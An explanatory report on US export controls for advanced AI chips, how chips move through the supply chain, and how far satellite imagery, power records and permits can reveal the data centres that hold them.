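# Can regulators see where AI chips go? Monitoring GPU data centres and enforcing chip export rules

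## The chips, the rules and the route to the data centre

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips, mainly to keep them out of China. An AI chip is a processor used to train and run AI models. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and the leading seller is the American company Nvidia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the restrictions.

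To enforce the chip export rules, BIS has to know where the chips end up. Cloud and chip companies have argued that this is easier than it sounds, because the installations that matter are too large to hide and someone already monitors them. They conclude that a licence requirement covering most of the world adds cost without improving security. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of the hardware, the law and the chip trade.

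### From one chip to a cluster

Training a large AI model takes many chips. Manufacturers mount the chips in servers, and a standard recent AI server holds eight GPUs. Servers slide into a rack, a steel cabinet about two metres tall. An ordinary rack holds a few of these servers, though Nvidia now also sells complete racks in which 72 GPUs work as one machine. Fast network links join racks into a cluster, a large group of AI chips that can work on one task. The data centre is the building that houses, powers and cools the equipment. It may contain one company's cluster or the equipment of dozens of unrelated customers.

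Chips differ considerably in speed, so a simple count is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts often convert counts to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would supply the same computing power.

### What counts as a controlled chip

US export rules sort chips by Total Processing Performance, or TPP. The current definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule aimed mainly at chip factories:

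TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and neural networks spend most of their computing time doing this. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers' datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed printed on the datasheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers multiplied. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts, and if it has several processing units, their values are added together.

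Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the main version of the H100, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a technique for skipping calculations that involve zeros. BIS counts only the speed without sparsity, which is half as much, 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 bits gives a TPP of 15,832. The TPP is the same at 16 bits, because the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long.

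The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800. In BIS's example, a chip reaches it with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. The H100's TPP is more than three times the threshold. Buyers could get around a speed limit alone by ordering more of a smaller chip, so a second test uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's advanced logic silicon. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls into the top category if its density is 5.92 or more. The H100, with about 814 square millimetres of silicon, has a density of around 19. A second category covers somewhat weaker data-centre chips. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming PCs, fall outside both categories if their TPP is under 4,800.

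TPP does not measure memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but its larger, faster memory makes it the better chip for many AI tasks. When BIS loosened its policy on some sales to China in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it capped memory bandwidth at 6,500 gigabytes a second as well as TPP at 21,000.

A controlled chip remains controlled when it is installed in a server, because the rules also cover computers that contain such chips. The filing instructions that the website CustomsMobile reproduced in August 2026 told licence applicants to enter the total TPP for each item, which for a server with eight H100s would be the sum of their TPPs, 126,656.

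### What BIS does, and how far its rules reach

BIS draws its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and exercises them through a long code, the Export Administration Regulations. Its stated reason for controlling AI chips is military. In the 2025 rule BIS argued that advanced AI could improve the design of weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and make military decisions faster and more accurate. The act also lets BIS put rules into force without first inviting comment, which may help explain how often they have changed. Nor does the agency always hold the pen. BIS attributed its latest rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI.)

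An export licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. Whether a seller needs one generally depends on how the rules classify the item, which country it is going to, who will use it and for what, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. BIS and other agencies review licence applications with a presumption of denial for some destinations and case by case for others. They can attach conditions to an approval. The same system covers reexports, from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties within a foreign country.

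Most of these chips never enter the United States on their way to a foreign buyer. Nvidia owns no chip factory, and its main manufacturer, TSMC, is Taiwanese. US law applies to these chips through the foreign direct product rule. A chip made abroad falls under US export rules if the chip, the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant is the direct product of certain US technology or software. BIS considers it extremely hard to build chips above the thresholds without American technology and tools, so few such chips fall outside the rule.

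BIS enforced the rule in June 2026, when it imposed a penalty of about $36 million on the German company Bosch, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Two of Bosch's German subsidiaries had supplied sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei without US licences. They had made these goods in Germany, but with equipment and components derived from US technology.

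An AI chip can be subject to US rules without needing a licence. For example, it can go from Taiwan to Germany without anyone applying to BIS, provided that neither the buyer nor the use triggers a separate restriction.

BIS sorts countries into groups to decide which destinations need a licence. Country group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, which for this purpose covers Hong Kong, while the rules list Macau separately, as Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Cambodia left the group in February 2026, after the State Department had taken it off its own embargo list. Licence requirements for AI chips also apply to many countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which BIS drew up because of concerns about national security and missile technology.

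Whether a sale needs a licence depends on who owns the buyer as well as where the chips are going, and a customs form is a poor guide to ownership. Since November 2023 a seller has needed a licence to supply any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in D:5 or Macau, a rule BIS restated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A sale to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore needs a licence even if the servers stay in Singapore.

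### One chip's journey

Suppose an Nvidia GPU ends up in a rented server in Malaysia. Somebody keeps a record of it at every step on the way, but most of these records stay in company files unless BIS has a reason to ask for them.

Nvidia, the designer, holds the technical specifications and its order book. BIS can easily get the specifications because Nvidia publishes the important ones. Nvidia is also one of 33 companies that BIS named in January 2025 as approved chip designers, so a factory may rely on Nvidia's statement that a chip falls below the thresholds.

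TSMC, the foundry, prints the circuits on silicon wafers and can also package the finished chip with its memory. It knows how many chips it has made and for which designer, but not necessarily how fast they are, because contracts may bar it from analysing a customer's design file. BIS had also found that designers working for forbidden buyers could misstate a chip's performance. Foundries must therefore presume that an advanced logic chip is controlled. A statement from a trusted designer or a low enough transistor count can overcome that presumption.

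Foundries also send BIS a quarterly report on designers that BIS has provisionally accepted but not yet put on the approved list. The report gives each designer's name, its products and the quantity sold. Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon were all on the approved list from the start, so the reports leave out the companies that design most of the AI chips sold outside China. That is reasonable enough for a rule meant to catch disguised orders at the foundry, but it gives little help to an official who wants to know where Nvidia's chips went.

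The server maker then installs the GPU alongside seven others. Its production and sales records can link a chip's serial number to a server and the server to a customer. These may be the most useful records in the supply chain for tracing chips, and they belong to a private company, often one outside the United States.

The customer at this point is often not the final user. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) quotes Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as a source on this chain. He said a chip may pass from the server manufacturer to a distributor and then a reseller before it reaches its end user, and that each sale is an opportunity for diversion, in which the chip goes to a place or user other than the one authorised or declared. The distributor and the reseller each keep invoices, shipping papers and any information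 the buyer gave about the intended use. The freight company knows where it delivered the shipment, and a bank knows who paid, which can be revealing when the payer is not the buyer named on the papers.

Whether the US government learns of the shipment depends largely on the route. If the server leaves from an American port, the exporter ordinarily files an electronic declaration with the US government, but if it goes straight from Taiwan to Malaysia, the customs paperwork goes to Taiwanese and Malaysian officials. Until 19 November 2026, a sale to a genuinely Malaysian company did not need a US licence, so BIS would have received no application. Such a sale now needs a licence under a new requirement for five countries, and a seller supplying a US-headquartered company in Malaysia can avoid the licence only by reporting the transaction.

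A licence application gives BIS far more information than a customs form. The requirements are strictest for licensed sales of H200-class chips to China. For these, BIS requires the chip's specifications, an account of the buyer's physical security and know-your-customer checks (its inquiries into its own customers), and a list of remote users with links to China, Russia, Iran and five other places. But all of this describes what the parties intend before the chips leave, and false statements are hard to tell from true ones until somebody checks.

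The data-centre owner knows which machines it has installed and how much electricity they draw. Sometimes one company owns the building and another owns the servers, so each has only part of this information. The tenant, who rents the computing power, may be in a third country and never see the hardware. The operator has the tenant's contract and payment details and can log who connected, when and from where. Morrison Foerster recommends that its clients keep such logs, partly because investigators may later want them. The tenant usually knows best what it is computing. The November 2026 rule requires operators to look into who owns their customers, but the answers will stay with the operator unless it applies for a licence or an investigator asks for them.

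BIS has several ways to get information about exports. The regulations require export records to be kept for five years, and the agency can issue administrative subpoenas. It also uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' voluntary disclosures and end-use checks, in which officials visit to confirm that goods are where the exporter said they would be and are being used as declared. These methods have produced cases, but they work less well at a distance. Feldgoise told Tavenner that when chips are made outside the United States, it is much harder for American law enforcement to detect diversion or step in.

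### The rules by date

- October 2022: BIS introduced the first controls on advanced AI chips and computers containing them, and on goods bound for supercomputers in China, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).
- October 2023: After finding that chips just outside the first thresholds could train AI models nearly as well, BIS revised the thresholds and extended the licence requirement to more countries in a second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).
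- January 2025: BIS published the AI Diffusion Framework, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide, and followed it a day later with the foundry rule.
- May 2025: BIS announced on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply in full, that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Framework and would not enforce it.
- January 2026: BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of H200-class and weaker chips from the United States to China and Macau, subject to conditions.
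- November 2026: In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS required licences for chips going to data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies from D:5 or Macau, added the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Framework.

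## The argument that large clusters cannot be hidden

Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, an American software and cloud company, gave the fullest public version of the industry's case. He attacked the AI Diffusion Framework in three posts on Oracle's blog between December 2024 and February 2025, as the Biden administration finished and published it. Glueck knows the cloud business, but he was not neutral, because Oracle rents out GPUs around the world and would have been subject to the rule.

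The first post, Glueck's *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (2024), mostly warned that Chinese suppliers would win any market that American companies could not freely serve. The claim about hiding comes from the second, Glueck's *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025). Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Only very large clusters threaten national security. Ordinary cloud data centres hold far too few GPUs to matter.
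2. Very large clusters are impossible to hide. The data centres that can train frontier models (the most capable of their time) hold hundreds of thousands of GPUs and "draw so much power you can see them from Mars".
3. Cloud providers closely monitor the chips in commercial clouds, because those chips earn revenue.
4. Nobody could secretly divert or pool enough of these chips to cause concern without getting caught.

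Glueck concluded that the government should identify the largest installations, who controls them and who their customers are, and then regulate only those installations and the riskiest uses. The uses he named were designing weapons of mass destruction and developing frontier models that might lead to artificial general intelligence. He objected to licensing for countries other than China, but not to export controls as such. In the third post, *America Last?* (2025), he accepted that the controls help to keep large quantities of the newest GPUs out of China.

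Glueck also described most cloud GPUs as "on rails", meaning that each is tied to a particular system, such as a bank's checks for money laundering, and cannot serve another purpose. That restriction comes more from the software and the contract than from the chip. An H100 removed from a bank's server room can still train a language model. Glueck's first post relied on this flexibility. It argued that engineers can combine GPUs in almost limitless numbers, which he called "Mario's Law", so a rival with weaker chips can catch up by using more of them.

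Premises 3 and 4 are mainly about chips that American cloud providers own and run. Glueck argued that the end user of a GPU in a cloud is the provider, not its customer, and that "we know exactly where these GPUs are". That is easy to believe of Oracle's own equipment, but a server that a distributor sells to a Malaysian company never appears in Oracle's records. Even if all four premises were true of American clouds, they would support lighter rules for American cloud companies but have very little bearing on anyone else who buys the chips.

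### Nvidia's version and its retreat

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, extended the argument to buyers in general. On 17 May 2025, four days after BIS announced that it was dropping the AI Diffusion Framework, he said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). Huang gave two reasons. The first was that Nvidia's Grace Blackwell system, with 72 GPUs, weighs nearly two tons, so nobody can carry one away in a backpack. The second was that buyers know diversion is forbidden and monitor themselves because they want to keep buying.

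The weight of these systems is not much of an obstacle. Fourteen of them together contain about a thousand GPUs and weigh less than 28 tons, which a couple of shipping containers can carry. Nvidia's chips also go into much lighter eight-GPU servers.

Self-monitoring has a different weakness, because the buyer Nvidia knows may not be the company that ends up with the chips. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia attributed $23.7 billion of revenue, 18% of the total, to customers billed in Singapore, while shipments to Singapore came to less than 2%, as Caro (2026) points out in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*. Nvidia said that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing. This is an ordinary business practice, but it shows that a seller's accounts may reveal little about where its products are.

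By June 2026 Huang had moved to a more defensible position. He told shareholders that smuggled data centres were a dead end because advanced clusters need continuing support and Nvidia would not support or repair diverted systems, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026). This must be partly right, since large clusters are difficult to run. Yet the same article reports that a server with Nvidia's B300 chips sells for about $1 million on China's grey market, nearly double the American list price, and buyers who pay that much presumably expect the machines to work.

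On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This was his first public acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also testified that he had learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, was diverting chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang therefore already knew of the investigation when he said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that, when challenged at the hearing about his earlier statements, Huang said they were not a lie, because he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

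Despite this admission, Huang had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers do not send chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. In *Jensen Huang hearing*, Mollman and Feldman (2026) report that he said the diversion happens after computer manufacturers have built the chips into systems, and that he called knowing the end users "a real problem". In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he conceded that no company could stop smuggling alone.

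This does not contradict Glueck's claim about American cloud providers, but it removes the broader assurance that buyers everywhere monitor themselves. Huang did not estimate how many chips smugglers had taken, so his testimony alone cannot show whether diversion is large enough to worry about.

### The building, the chips, the user and the work

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the ambiguity of the word "see". An observer might see that a building draws a lot of power, what chips it contains, who is using them, or what they are computing. Each of Glueck's claims depends on seeing a different combination of these.

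| Claim | What somebody has to observe |
|---|---|
| Premise 1: only very large clusters matter | Nothing directly. It is a claim about what smaller groups of chips can do |
| Premise 2: very large clusters are visible | The building |
| Premise 3: providers monitor their chips | The chips and the user, and also the work if providers are to know how customers use them |
| Premise 4: large-scale diversion would come to light | The chips, counted when sold and again at their supposed location |
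| Conclusion: regulate the largest sites and riskiest uses | The building, the user and the work |

Premise 2 is the easiest to believe and helps enforcement the least. A satellite image or an electricity bill can show that a large data centre exists, but export rules depend on which chips it contains and who owns or uses them. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, distinguishes the arms-control terms completeness, which means accounting for every relevant GPU, and correctness, which means establishing that the known chips are being used as declared. Finding a data centre does not by itself establish either one.

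Much therefore depends on Premise 1. If it is true, the buildings that matter are the ones anyone can see, and officials can follow up each one. Otherwise, officials need to know about the chips, users and work at sites that nobody would notice from outside.

Glueck's own proposal also needs more than visibility. He asked the government to find out who controls the largest installations and who their customers are, which seeing a site does not reveal. The request is sensible, but it depends on an inventory of sites, owners and tenants that somebody has to compile from mostly private records. Licensing is one way to build that inventory, and a narrower reporting duty might be another.

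### Do only very large clusters matter?

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, splits this assumption into two conditions. Training advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and models that developers can train without such clusters must remain harmless. The paper is about limits on training rather than export controls, but premise 1 depends on the same two conditions.

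Parshall estimates that about 20,000 H100s could perform 10^27 calculations, enough for a very large training run, in two years. They would draw about 32 megawatts, and satellites readily detect facilities that draw more than about 10. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 calculations. At Parshall's rate, 2,000 H100s could do the same number of calculations in about 16 months, drawing a little over 3 megawatts. Such a cluster is at most a hundredth of the size Glueck had in mind, and well below Parshall's threshold for easy detection by satellite.

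The comparison overstates what the small cluster can do. Parshall's rate holds only if the chips never stop, and a developer also needs computing power for the many experiments that precede a final run. GPT-5 is no longer a frontier model, and the developer would be further behind the frontier by the end of a 16-month run.

Whether that lag is reassuring depends on the danger. If the aim is to keep the United States ahead of China, a model that arrives late has lost much of its value, and the largest clusters remain decisive. But a model that could help someone build a biological weapon is no less dangerous because better models exist. Parshall estimates that training methods are improving about threefold a year. At that pace, a result that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years, even without faster chips. Premise 1 is therefore much stronger for one of Glueck's dangerous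 uses, frontier development, than for the other, weapons.

#### Small lots

A buyer can collect the chips for a large cluster through many modest purchases, none of which would attract attention, and Mario's Law implies that these purchases add up.

The collection becomes visible once somebody assembles it in one place, as defenders of premise 1 can point out, but by then it may be too late to enforce an export control. If the building is in China, BIS cannot recover the chips. An observer outside also cannot tell whether the building holds smuggled Nvidia chips, licensed ones or Chinese ones. Detecting the finished cluster helps most where the US government can still put pressure on the owner, as it may be able to in Malaysia.

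#### Training across several sites

Developers prefer to train a model in one place because the chips constantly exchange results. In the usual method, groups of chips hold copies of the same model, process different data, and combine their corrections after every step. Newer methods such as DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) let each site take many steps alone before it shares its accumulated corrections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an experiment on a small language model, with 150 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), in which exchanging corrections only every 500 steps gave results similar to ordinary training.

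Frontier models are far larger, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) left open how far such methods could keep up with them. The developers of Covenant-72B, a 2026 model, have since compressed the data passing between sites about 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. Rahman calibrated a simulation of distributed training partly against this model.

Rahman then used the simulation to test an extreme case, in which each site has at most 16 H100-equivalents and the sites are connected by household-speed internet. Reaching 10^25 calculations within two years took 34 sites and about $31 million of hardware. Reaching 10^26 in the same time took 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion, and the resulting model would be only about as good as one trained in a single place with a fifth of the computing power, which is roughly the estimated training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023.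 A developer would use this method to train a frontier model only if it had no better option.

But the limit of 16 comes from a proposed international treaty, and US export rules contain no similar limit. An evader could use much larger sites, and Rahman found that costs then rise far less steeply. Parshall, who built on the same simulator, found that splitting a run barely changes the computing power required unless the sites are numerous, short of memory and poorly connected. If Parshall's 20,000 H100s were divided among ten sites, each would draw a little over 3 megawatts. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a covert run of this kind, and each extra site adds a landlord, a power contract and more people who might talk. Still, it would be rash to base a rule on the assumption that a frontier-scale run must happen in one enormous building.

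Splitting a training run also weakens premise 3. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a customer who divides one among several cloud providers to stay below reporting thresholds, much as money launderers break up deposits. Each provider could monitor its own chips carefully and still see only a paying customer with modest usage.

#### Running models

A trained model needs chips every time somebody uses it. This use, called inference, suits small sites better than training does, because servers answering separate requests don't need to exchange results. *Beyond Training* (2026) says that the largest models have generally needed tightly connected clusters even for inference, which makes them easier to detect. But it also warns that many small deployments could together rival a large one without any of them becoming detectable.

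The user also does not have to train the model. Glueck himself mocked the draft rule for controlling some models while exempting identical ones released openly. Anyone can download an open model, and the scarce input is then the chips to run it.

A few servers can serve only a few users, but this limits harm only for uses that depend on volume, such as surveillance of a whole population or large numbers of AI agents working at once. Even those uses depend on the total number of servers, which an owner can spread over as many buildings as it likes. Premise 1 is therefore weaker for running models than for training them.

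#### Military uses that need few chips

BIS justifies the controls on military grounds, but much military computing, such as recognising vehicles in drone footage, does not require a frontier cluster. Parshall estimates that sixteen H100s with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 American households. They would fit in a small room on any base. Glueck conceded that adversaries can do plenty of harm without the most sophisticated models.

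At the Senate hearing, Huang defended Nvidia's position that China's military was unlikely to depend on American technology, according to Mollman. That may well be right, but the military can still make good use of American chips without depending on them.

A better defence of premise 1 is that no export rule could keep a few dozen chips from a determined government, and that China can make chips good enough for small jobs anyway. On this view, the controls could only ever limit quantity, and small military users are a poor test of any rule, broad or narrow. This defence is persuasive, but it changes the premise from "only large clusters are worth controlling" to "only large quantities are worth controlling". Ten thousand chips spread across fifty ordinary buildings are a large quantity but not a large cluster, so Glueck's argument about visibility does not cover them.

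## What can be seen of a data centre from outside

Glueck's second premise, that very large clusters are impossible to hide, rests mostly on how much electricity they use. A big cluster needs a big power supply, and because chips turn almost all of that power into heat, it also needs a large cooling plant. Much of this equipment stands outdoors. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) uses the same fact to argue that governments could verify an agreement on AI, because computing hardware is bulky and therefore easier to monitor than data or algorithms. That comparison is correct, but it sets a low standard, because algorithms can fit on a memory stick.

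### The power arithmetic

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The ordinary processors, memory, fans and network cards in its server bring the total to about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, which is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. Cooling and electrical losses add to this. If they bring the total to about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, an eight-chip server needs 12 kilowatts, 1,000 chips need 1.5 megawatts and 100,000 need 150 megawatts.

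The figure is the same for a real data centre, Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis. It had 200,000 GPUs and a published capacity of 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per GPU, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. This may be a little low for the peak load that a builder has to plan for. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how that research group estimates the size of AI data centres, adds 14% for other computing equipment and then 20% to 40% for cooling and losses. This would raise 1.3 kilowatts to between 1.8 and 2.1.

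The largest sites are too large to hide. In early November 2026, the biggest in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* was New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic. It had about 1,037 megawatts of IT power (the power available to the computing equipment), compared with the average of about 800 megawatts used by the city of San Diego. New Carlisle could power about 700,000 H100s, and premise 2 is true for installations of that size.

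### Images, heat, grid connections and permits

From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse, a large box with a flat roof. Epoch AI tells them apart by looking for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. Warehouses tend to have loading bays and lorries instead. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2, in which each pixel covers ten metres, are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. To count the fans on a cooling unit, an analyst needs commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less.

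Such images are very good for checking what a company says about a known site. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that it had completed the steel structures of a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman. The Federation of American Scientists found an image taken 18 days earlier that showed unfinished foundations. At Colossus, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines when xAI had permits for 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after residents complained.

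Finding a site that nobody has mentioned is much harder. The Federation considers satellite images poorly suited to the task, because even very large data centres may look too generic to identify. Epoch AI usually starts with a news report, a company announcement or somebody else's database. For example, it learned from *The New York Times* that Amazon was building in Mississippi, searched images of the right county for freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they matched an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

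Heat should be the most direct signal, since it closely tracks power use. Wasil and colleagues' *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes infrared imaging as particularly promising for finding concealed data centres. The commercial tools are new. The company SatVu launched its second thermal satellite, which can pick out details 3.5 metres across, in March 2026, and the Federation still lists thermal monitoring of data centres as a topic for future research. Ordinary images sometimes give a cruder sign of activity, because spinning fans leave coloured smears. Epoch AI used such smears in its *Satellite Explorer* to judge that one building on a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia was running. Neither signal can distinguish one kind of chip from another.

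A site's grid connection limits how much power it can take from the network. The Memphis utility published the planned capacity of one substation at Colossus, 150 megawatts, and the Federation inferred that a second substation of similar size could supply about the same. The utility's announcement supported the estimate. Electricity records are more informative than the look of a substation, because AI clusters draw power at a steady rate day and night while most commercial buildings do not. But *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that cold stores, telephone exchanges, some factories and cryptocurrency mines have steady loads too. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, some drawing hundreds of megawatts. The records also belong to the utility, so an American official needs either the host country's cooperation or spies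 to get them for a foreign site.

Permits can be the most informative source. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Companies often install enough backup for the whole site, so the total indicates the site's peak load, although this rule is becoming less reliable for the largest AI data centres. Applications may also include blueprints, an address and the owner's name, but the named owner may be a holding company. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, by Cleanview, a company that sells such data, notes that Meta has operated through one called Wildcat LLC. The United States is also unusually open with such records, whereas the export rules concern data centres abroad, where governments publish less.

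### From cooling fans to a chip count

Epoch AI combines these signals to estimate how much computing power a site holds. When it does not already know the chips, it proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Analysts identify the type of cooling equipment in a satellite image, count the units and measure the fans.
2. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts those measurements into the heat that each unit can remove.
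3. IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead. The division is necessary because the plant also removes heat from lighting and power supplies.
4. Analysts infer the type of chip from estimates of what the owner had acquired by then, allowing three months between sale and installation.
5. Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead). The overheads cover everything in the computer halls apart from the AI chips themselves.
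6. Multiplying the number of chips by each one's peak 8-bit speed, and dividing by the H100's, gives H100-equivalents.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, for example, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts by the industry's usual formula. Epoch AI assumes that a Google site's total power is at most 1.2 times its IT power, so the towers could serve 175 to 210 megawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 237 megawatts and 199,000 H100-equivalents.

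The power estimates are not always this close, but Epoch AI expects 80% of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 100 megawatts probably has between about 70 and 140. Large errors tend to come from misidentifying equipment. Analysts first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which is implausibly high for a building of that size. The method does not work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside, though they can hold tens of thousands of chips.

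The inference in step 4 is much weaker for enforcing export rules, because an analyst who relies on estimates of what a company has acquired will not discover chips missing from those estimates. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that this data centre, on the same Inner Mongolian campus, has 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that its halls contain Huawei's own Ascend chips. That assumption is very likely right, since Huawei makes them. But if the same halls were filled with H100s, they would hold about 40% more computing power and the fans on the roof would be the same.

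The other limitation is coverage. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* described 75 sites in August 2026. By 3 December, the group estimated that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will reach about 100 megawatts, and most of those it tracks are in the United States. However, it warns that smaller data centres are harder to find and could together hold a significant amount of computing power. A catalogue of the largest sites suits Glueck's premise, but as an inventory of exported chips it would leave out a great deal.

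### Where a cluster stops standing out

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed proposals for international AI agreements and asked at what size a facility would escape each method of detection. They found that cooling equipment still makes facilities with 10,000 H100-equivalents mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, but that detection becomes much harder below that size.

| H100s | Power at 1.5 kW each | Typical cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
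|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 150 kW | Small packaged units; everything fits in a 12-metre container | Similar units cool 43% of US commercial buildings |

Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for a determined agency to check. The same study estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary commercial customers have loads similar to the smallest of these.

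The 10-megawatt threshold is less certain than it looks. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it rests on a single analysis, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all those below, but the sample included only four smaller sites, the largest at 3.2 megawatts. The result is therefore weak evidence about sites between 3 and 10 megawatts. The analysis also did not measure how many factories the program would wrongly flag in a search of a whole country. Intelligence agencies, however, may well see more than a researcher with public images can.

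A threshold in megawatts also becomes less useful as chips improve. Ten megawatts can run about 6,700 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that chips' performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site filled with new chips two years later would have about 2.5 times as much computing power.

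All of this assumes that the owner does nothing to avoid notice. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner actively concealed them, although they thought the larger size would be difficult to conceal and stressed that the whole range was very uncertain. Nobody has published a good test of how well such concealment would work. The known sites are poor evidence of what a careful government could hide, because they are the ones somebody found.

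Counting chips from the supply side puts an upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That limit would still be larger than the largest cluster in the world, so the count alone could not rule out a hidden cluster of that size.

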